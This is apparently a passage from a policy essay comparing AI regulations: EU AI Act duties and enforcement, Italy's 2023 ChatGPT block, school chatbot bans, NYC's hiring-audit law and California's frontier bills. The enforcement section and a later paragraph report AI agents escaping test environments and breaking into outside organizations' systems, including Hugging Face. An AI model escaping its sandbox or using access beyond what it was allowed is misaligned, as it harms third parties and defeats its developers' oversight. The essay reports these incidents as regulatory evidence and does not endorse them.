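- run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for everything from design changes to complaints;
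- certify that the product meets the rules, register it in an EU database and report serious incidents.

In most cases the company certifies its own software. Employers that buy the software must assign a trained person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants about its use.

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's value. Users would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

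Those figures leave out the largest expense for a new firm. A study for the Commission estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. A start-up with a single €170,000 product would spend more on the system than the product is worth. A company with 50 such products would spend €3,860 to €6,600 per product on setup, and many large manufacturers already have a system they could adapt. Like the GDPR's fixed compliance costs, this expense favors established firms. These numbers are all forecasts based on the 2021 proposal, and no firm has yet had to meet the high-risk duties.

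### What a model developer has to do

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, but the European Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of any such model must document how it made the model, explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Some developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

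The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A common way to estimate the number of operations is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes about 1.2 × 10^25 and is above it. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is nonetheless not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

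Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for models across the EU, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for uses.

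### Can any of this delay or stop a training run?

Developers don't need the Commission's permission to train a model. Under the guidelines, a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run that gives a model its general abilities. The developer should estimate beforehand how many operations the run will take. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. A company could therefore approve a large run on Monday, start training on Tuesday and notify the Commission the following week.

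The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer to slowing frontier development. In its fourth commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies promise to decide whether to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. That could stop a training run, but the company sets the criteria and makes the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* shows that companies can use lighter tests during development, at points they choose. A full assessment is due before the model goes on the market, and again later in some circumstances.

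The Commission's own strongest powers also concern the market. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, once an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. These could perhaps include a pause in training, but the article doesn't mention one. Like a hold on release, a withdrawal from Europe would reduce the company's sales but leave its researchers elsewhere free to work on the next model.

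It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company never sells. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says that the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, but the Commission says that the duties run from the start of pre-training. Both can be true if the duties cover the training of models that are later released, but then a model that stays inside the company might not be covered. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) narrows this gap by saying that the exemption for purely internal use doesn't extend to systemic-risk models. But that passage is about models that a company has built into its own system, and it may not apply to a research tool used only in California.

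The model rules can therefore make frontier development more expensive and more visible to regulators. They would slow it noticeably only if a company judged its own model too dangerous or changed its plans to avoid losing the European market.

### OpenAI, Mistral and the text of the model rules

Some of the best evidence on who shaped the Act comes from documents that Time magazine obtained through freedom-of-information requests and published in June 2023. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials it was worried about general-purpose systems being included in the high-risk category. OpenAI argued in a white paper it sent them that September that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could use it for high-risk purposes. It also opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work.

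The Parliament's June 2023 version left that idea out and gave developers of such models a separate, shorter list of duties. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, though he withdrew the remark within days.

OpenAI asked for a change and got much of it, while critics of the GDPR can't show as much for Google or Facebook. Whether this was capture depends on whether the rejected amendment would have been better for the public. It would have put a recipe-writing tool through much the same procedure as software that ranks job applicants, so OpenAI had a reasonable argument as well as an interest in the outcome. Other technology companies made similar arguments, and it's hard to say how much OpenAI's lobbying mattered. The Parliament also added duties for models that the Commission had never proposed, which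 a company in control of the law would not have included.

The most serious challenge to those duties came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, shortly before the final negotiations, they circulated a paper opposing binding rules for "foundation models", as people then called them. They wanted codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself.

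Two promising AI developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the model rules. One of Mistral's advisers and shareholders was Cédric O, who had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, so this is also a case of the revolving door. But the French and German governments had their own reasons to protect the firms, since they wanted Europe to have AI companies that didn't depend on the United States. They might have taken the same position without any lobbying.

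The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models but limited the strictest ones to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Outsiders thought GPT-4 was above that threshold and Mistral's models were below it. The two companies and the three governments got a lighter law, though not the self-regulation they had asked for. This is partial evidence of capture that weakens rules. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had listened to arguments about European independence.

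### How the Code of Practice changed between drafts

The Act left much of the detail to the Code of Practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and they took comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups. This gave companies another chance to influence the rules on technical questions that few voters follow.

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, would have required developers to report a systemic-risk model two weeks before training began, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Google and Meta then complained publicly that the Code went too far. The third draft, in March 2025, dropped performance indicators and gave companies more freedom in how to meet the Code's aims, LexisNexis (2025) reported. The guidelines that the Commission published alongside the final Code allow developers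 to give notice after training has started.

Carpenter and Moss would look for this sort of change between drafts as evidence of capture, but the loss of advance notice has an innocent explanation. The Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after they learn that a model will pass the threshold, and a voluntary code couldn't easily demand more. Advance notice would also have done little to slow developers, because the Commission would have had no power to refuse. Dropping the performance indicators may matter more, because it is harder to prove that a company has broken a promise when nobody has defined how to measure compliance.

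Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and others signed the final Code of July 2025. Meta refused, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports, and argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the law and can expect more questions from the AI Office, according to Christoph. Meta's refusal suggests that the Code places some burden on developers, because one of the largest companies could easily have signed a document that only protected large companies.

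### Why the use rules were the ones that slipped

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Firms that put high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, got another year, until August 2, 2028. The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on August 2, 2026, as planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

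The official reason for the delay is that companies didn't have the technical standards they needed. The high-risk duties are broad, and a firm that must make its software "accurate" wants to know how accurate is enough. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write those standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, shows that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. National governments were late too. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters its substantive enforcement phase") that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who its contact point for enforcement would be.

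In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause in both the high-risk rules and the model rules. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day, but in November the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. The companies got most of what they wanted on the high-risk rules, which cover uses, but no delay in enforcing the model rules.

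The timing of the delay doesn't show capture, because the missing standards are a good enough reason for it. Company employees do much of the work in standards bodies, so industry could in principle have caused the shortage it complained about, but nobody has shown that it did so on purpose. The delay benefited firms that sell or use high-risk systems and hurt job applicants, who have to wait another 16 months for protection against badly tested software.

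Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment didn't help firms much either. She thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, and that the EU delayed them without fixing them. If she's right, the burden on everyday uses will arrive nearly intact in December 2027, and the delay will look like a temporary exception to the prediction about visible measures.

For now, the EU's choice is evidence against that prediction. A government that wanted to appear active while burdening users would have kept the rules on hiring and schools, which most voters can understand, and delayed the rules on model training. One reason the EU didn't may be that the high-risk rules burden thousands of European firms, while most developers of systemic-risk models are American, so the use rules carried more political risk at home. If so, the decision owed less to principle, but it still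 shows that pressure from ordinary businesses can protect everyday uses of AI.

The amendment did add one very visible use rule, a ban from December 2, 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal over such images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. It places little burden on ordinary users and addresses a harm people had already suffered, so it isn't a good example of symbolic regulation either.

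### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The questions covered security, outside testing and how the companies monitor models after release.

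Several developers had by then reported that models had escaped their tests and broken into other organizations' computers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such cases. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews article, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organizations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

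According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI also failed to file a report that the Act required about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). So far, the known enforcement of the model rules consists of questions, with no public fine or recall.

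Four months is too short to call enforcement weak. The French regulator's first large cookie fines came more than two years after the GDPR took effect. Staffing is a better reason for doubt. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. Developers also know far more about their products than the people checking them do, as Boeing knew more about its planes than the FAA did.

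### Which European delays the Act can explain

People in Europe have had to wait for several AI products. The best-known cases from 2023 to 2025 mostly involve laws other than the AI Act, though critics often blame the Act.

| Product | Approximate delay in the EU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 2 months, to July 2023 | Data protection: the Irish regulator wanted more information |
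| Meta's AI assistant | 9 months, to March 2025 | Data protection: the Irish regulator objected to training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 5 months, to April 2025 | Competition: Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, which makes large platforms work with rivals' products |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Under 3 months, to February 2025 | OpenAI named no specific law |

The AI Act's model duties didn't apply until August 2025, and its high-risk duties still don't, so neither could have prohibited any of these launches. OpenAI also initially held Sora back in Britain and Switzerland, where the Act isn't law. Companies may still have hesitated because they didn't know what the Act would require. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new image-reading models from Europe because regulation there was unpredictable, but its main complaint was about the rules on using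 personal data for training.

The AI Act's harm to everyday usefulness has therefore been small so far, or at least hard to find. A fair test of the high-risk rules can't begin before December 2027. It should count the products that firms never launch as well as those they launch late, since research on Android apps suggests that missing launches were the GDPR's larger harm.

### Uses, models or developers

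Mowshowitz favors regulating models, arguing that a government that refuses to do so will end up regulating every use of AI, with paperwork and surveillance everywhere. The Act's high-risk rules partly support his argument. They require logs and oversight from every seller of hiring software and every employer that uses it. The boundaries of the high-risk category are also vague. In 2023, appliedAI, a German initiative, examined 106 company AI systems and couldn't tell whether 40% of them were high-risk. A firm that isn't sure may do the paperwork anyway.

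The high-risk rules don't cover every use of AI. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, and someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter doesn't have to keep logs or appoint an overseer. The model rules also require paperwork, including safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, but from far fewer organizations. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

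Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning project, takes the opposite view. He says safety is a property of applications, not of technologies, and compares AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb. His argument fits hiring well. The same language model may be harmless when used to proofread a CV but unfair when used to reject one, and testing the model alone can't show which will happen. France, Germany and Italy made a similar argument in 2023.

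The Hugging Face incident is harder for Ng to explain. OpenAI had not sold anyone an application when its agent left the test environment and broke into another company's systems. The test itself could be called a use and left to ordinary computer-crime law, but that would mostly punish the developer afterward. A rule requiring developers to secure their tests would have to apply before there was any product, which is close to what people mean by a model rule.

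Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the large developer itself fits this incident best. The rules would apply based on something about the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, whether or not a particular model was on the market. The EU has moved partway toward this. Companies that sign the Code commit to organizational duties, which include assigning responsibility for risks, funding that work properly and promoting a "healthy risk culture". But they take on these duties because they offer a model above the threshold in Europe. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation" and says there's no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

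A trigger based on the company would also stay focused on the frontier for longer than the threshold of 10^25 operations. The safety chapter's drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years, including many no longer near the frontier. The Act would then impose frontier duties on ordinary developers, and the model rules would begin to share the drawback that Mowshowitz sees in use rules. The Commission can prevent this by raising the threshold. A spending trigger, however, would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, whereas the Act already lets the Commission designate such a model.

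Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could make capture easier. A law aimed at perhaps ten companies spares everyone else the paperwork, but Stigler expected groups that small to lobby well, and the AI Office would depend on the same companies for most of its information. The July 2025 letter suggests that use rules have a different political weakness. They burden so many businesses that a large coalition, most of it outside the AI industry, can form to delay them.

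## Italy's ChatGPT block, school bans and New York City's hiring-audit law

The EU postponed its high-risk rules before any company had to obey them, so their burden on users can still only be predicted. Some older restrictions on AI use provide better evidence. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in the country for four weeks in 2023. American school districts banned chatbots, dropped the bans and then restored some. New York City required employers to audit their hiring software for bias.

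### Why ChatGPT left Italy and how it returned

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about the bug in the press and issued an emergency order on March 30.

The order covered much more than the bug. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four complaints under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. OpenAI hadn't told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and it had no way to keep out children under 13, whom OpenAI's own terms excluded. The Garante told OpenAI to stop processing the data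 of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users in response.

On April 11 the Garante set conditions for ChatGPT's return. Its decision, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, listed nine measures, seven of them due by April 30. OpenAI reopened the service on April 28, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported.

The Garante's later decision on a fine, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, lists the changes OpenAI said it had made. The company had explained on its website how it used personal data in training, and had given Europeans a form for objecting to this or asking for deletion. New users could read the privacy policy before signing up and had to enter a date of birth. Anyone who gave an age under 13 couldn't open an account, and teenagers had to confirm that a parent had agreed, though a child could still enter a false date of birth. OpenAI had not worked out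 how to correct false statements about people, but it would accept requests. It applied many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, so people in other countries also benefited, although the block applied only in Italy.

Only the complaint about training data might have affected frontier development. The Garante let OpenAI claim a "legitimate interest" in training on users' conversations, and asked it to give people a way to object to the use of their data from other sources. It didn't demand consent from everyone whose words OpenAI had collected from the internet, which the company could hardly have obtained, so OpenAI could go on training models much as before.

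### A fine that didn't survive in court

The last two measures caused more trouble. OpenAI hired an outside firm, Yoti, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. The Garante also wanted OpenAI to run an information campaign on television, on radio, in newspapers and online, with content agreed in advance. OpenAI instead arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers without consulting the regulator, which objected strongly.

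In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Its reasons included the campaign, the missing age checks, the legal basis for training, and OpenAI's failure to notify it of the March 2023 breach. ThePrint reported that OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period, which implies revenue of a little over €750,000.

A Rome court annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, ruling that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland's authority (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a base in a European country deals mainly with that country's authority. Ireland's authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The judge didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the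 fine as the only final decision of its kind on generative AI in Europe.

The 2023 block has a stronger legal basis because OpenAI had no recognized European base then, so any national authority could act. Even now, as the court noted, a national regulator can take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. The four-week emergency order led to more changes than the investigation and fine, which collapsed after three years.

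### What four weeks without ChatGPT cost

The block was sudden and applied only in Italy, which makes its effects unusually easy to study. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. For example, if the share of users who produce something on a given day rose from 23% to 25% in Italy and from 23% to 24% in the other countries, the estimated effect of the block would be 1 percentage point, because the other 1-point rise would probably have happened in Italy anyway.

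The actual estimate was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Italians did close fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 points, almost a third of the average of about 1.4%. But the drop was no longer significant at the 5% level once Kreitmeir and Raschky adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

Less experienced users did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes, though the gain in output soon shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time to faulty answers. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

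Many Italians looked for ways around the block. The usual way is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On a scale of 0 to 100, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above the expected level on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%. The productivity estimates therefore measure the effect of a block that some people could get around, and programmers could still use GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot.

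Critics of the block may remember a larger figure from the first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which appeared while the block was still in force and reported that output had fallen by about 50% for two days. That version measured output by software releases, which are rare. The daily chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and only among users who listed an employer or other organization. The 2024 version that replaced it covered more users and used broader measures.

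A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), did find a loss. It compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over about four months, including the whole block and the four weeks after it. Productivity fell by 6.4%, mostly among novices, and use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, activities such as reviewing other people's code increased by 9.6%.

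The two studies disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge work that cycles through design, coding and testing. That seems right, and their estimate is the better guide to the effect of the full block. However, over a longer period, something else is more likely to change in one country and not the others. Both studies concern ChatGPT as it was in 2023, and losing today's much more capable models would presumably harm programmers' work more.

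Investors appear to have been more worried than programmers. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* summarizes research by Jeremy Bertomeu and three co-authors, which found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse during the block than those of similar European firms. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit earns only about 0.5% of its value in four weeks, so even losing all its profit during the block would not explain a gap that large. If the estimate is right, shareholders were mostly pricing in the risk that Italy would keep restricting AI.

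### Schools that banned chatbots twice

Los Angeles's school district banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City's school district blocked it the next month. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same, according to *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" the technology, and by August Los Angeles was considering a looser policy.

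New York's block applied only to the district's own devices and networks. Pupils could still use ChatGPT on their own phones at lunch or on their own laptops for homework, so the block mainly affected children who had neither and teachers who wanted to use it in class. Because the rule was easy to avoid, the burden was small, but its effect on cheating was also limited.

The 2026 restrictions are more deliberate. On September 2, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI through eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026) reports that it covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total, and came with a new screen-time policy. The moratorium lasts one school year, according to News 12's *New York City schools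 ban student use of generative AI* (2026). Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students.

The districts have limited research to guide them. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education found only 52 that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

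That finding weakens the case for banning every use. A 12-year-old who asks a chatbot why dividing by a half makes a number bigger may learn something, while one who photographs the worksheet and copies out the answers probably won't. A school moratorium stops both uses in class, where a teacher could encourage the better one, but has much less effect at home, where children may be unsupervised. But the case for giving chatbots to young children is also weak, because only 3% of the papers can support conclusions about cause and effect. Waiting a year does little harm if the alternative is an untested product, and older pupils in New York can still use AI.

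A ban is also easier for parents to see than good teaching with AI, so the visible-effort model of airport security would predict too many bans. But the model doesn't show that New York's ban is one of the excess ones. Regulatory capture probably doesn't explain that ban, because AI companies want schools as customers and a moratorium shuts them out.

### The audits that few employers posted

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to choose among applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

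The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it passes 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 doesn't, and an employer that finds a disparity has no further duty under it, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. (Other discrimination laws still apply.)

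The audits also leave out age. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over claims that its software had rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit that compares only races and sexes could easily miss age discrimination.

Employers published few audits. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black had found results from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

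The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose software ranks 5,000 applicants and a recruiter interviews 20 of the top 200. The employer can say that the interview mattered more than the ranking, even though the ranking kept 4,800 people from being considered for an interview. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their software, and they don't have to publish that decision. *Null Compliance* is named after the resulting situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether a company has no such software, has software outside the rules, or is ignoring the law.

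This discretion also makes the published results hard to trust. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a strong incentive to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of its hiring-audit law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the agency handled complaints inconsistently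 and rarely looked for violations itself. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that software rejected them. The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, but penalties still start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), and that may be less than an audit costs.

Employers and software sellers gained from the narrow definition, so it is reasonable to suspect that capture weakened the rules. But software companies and civil rights groups both commented on the drafts, and a city agency with no experience of auditing algorithms could have written weak rules on its own. Local Law 144 fits the description of symbolic regulation better than the Italian block does, at least in its results, because it cost employers little and changed little for job applicants.

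### Why none of them slowed frontier development

Neither the school bans nor Local Law 144 limited training runs. The Italian order came closer, but the Garante settled for notices and ways to object. The revenue at stake in Italy was far too small to affect OpenAI's research budget.

Thousands of public bodies can restrict some use of AI, but very few can restrict how companies build it. A school district can't regulate a data center in another state, and the Garante's job is to enforce a privacy law. Rules on using AI would therefore outnumber rules on building it even if every official wanted to slow the frontier, so these rules don't prove that governments prefer burdening users to restraining developers. European politicians also didn't treat the Italian block as enough. The European Parliament voted to add duties for model developers less than two months after ChatGPT returned.

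These cases support the narrower claim that officials will quickly take away a useful tool before they have much evidence. Officials also reversed themselves quickly in 2023, when the tool was popular and the company was willing to negotiate. Local Law 144, by contrast, has stayed in force with few employers visibly complying, and a rule that bothers almost nobody creates little pressure for repeal. But burdensome rules can last too. American airports required passengers to remove their shoes for 19 years.

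New York's school moratorium will be a better test of motive because it expires. The moratorium will look like caution if the city spends the year finding out which uses help children learn and changes the rule to match, but simply renewing the ban would make it harder to dismiss the suspicion that it was mainly for show.

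## California's vetoed frontier bill and the state laws that followed

California can regulate frontier developers in ways a school board can't, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated the largest developers' models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, after signing more than a dozen narrower AI bills that month. A year later he signed a weaker bill on frontier models, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones. Taken alone, the 2024 decisions look like the predicted pattern of visible rules for everyday uses and none for frontier development, but the later bills don't fit it.

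### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, and versions that a company had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and build a way to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a biological weapon, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The state attorney general would have received the safety plans and could have sued if a model caused harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

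The bill would have let a company start a large training run without the state's permission, as long as its protections were in place. It might still have slowed frontier development, because it barred companies from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, except to train or test that model or to comply with the law. A company might therefore have been unable to use a dangerous model to help build its next one.

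OpenAI, Google, Meta and several trade groups opposed the bill. Mission Local reports that eight of California's members of Congress also opposed it, telling Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made many of them in August 2024. He removed a proposed agency called the Frontier Model Division and left a smaller Board of Frontier Models in its place. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could seek penalties only when harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

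### Why Newsom vetoed it, and what he signed

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. Extending the bill to smaller models could easily make this second problem worse, because more basic functions would fall under strict standards. Newsom preferred rules based on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

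The complaint about basic functions is the weaker of the two, because SB 1047 put its duties on the developer, mostly before release. Someone who used a large model to draft a letter would have had nothing extra to do.

In his veto message, Newsom cited the bills he had signed on "specific, known risks" as examples of work already under way. Two of them protected performers from AI copies of themselves, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. Others restricted election deepfakes, extended child abuse law to AI-made images, required clinics to tell patients when AI wrote a message to them, and stopped health insurers from letting software alone refuse care. These laws limited what ordinary users could do very little. The rules on election deepfakes restricted speech the most, and a federal court blocked them.

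The veto is weak evidence for the prediction about visible measures. Newsom came close to arguing that he had already acted, but the bills he signed mostly dealt with fraud and abuse. He also said California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, and he asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach to frontier models.

Capture that weakens regulation is a more plausible charge. Several of the largest developers wanted the bill stopped, and Newsom vetoed it. But by his own count, California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he might have protected them even if they hadn't asked.

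### How SB 53 shrank

The experts published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The next month, Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, around their advice (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law as an attempt to get similar results through disclosure instead of direct mandates.

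SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't set a standard for what a developer must commit to in its framework, so a developer can comply by meeting weak commitments.

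New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill as passed was closer to SB 1047 than the final law is, and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
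|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Required before release, with yearly outside audits | Company describes its own tests | Company describes its own tests |
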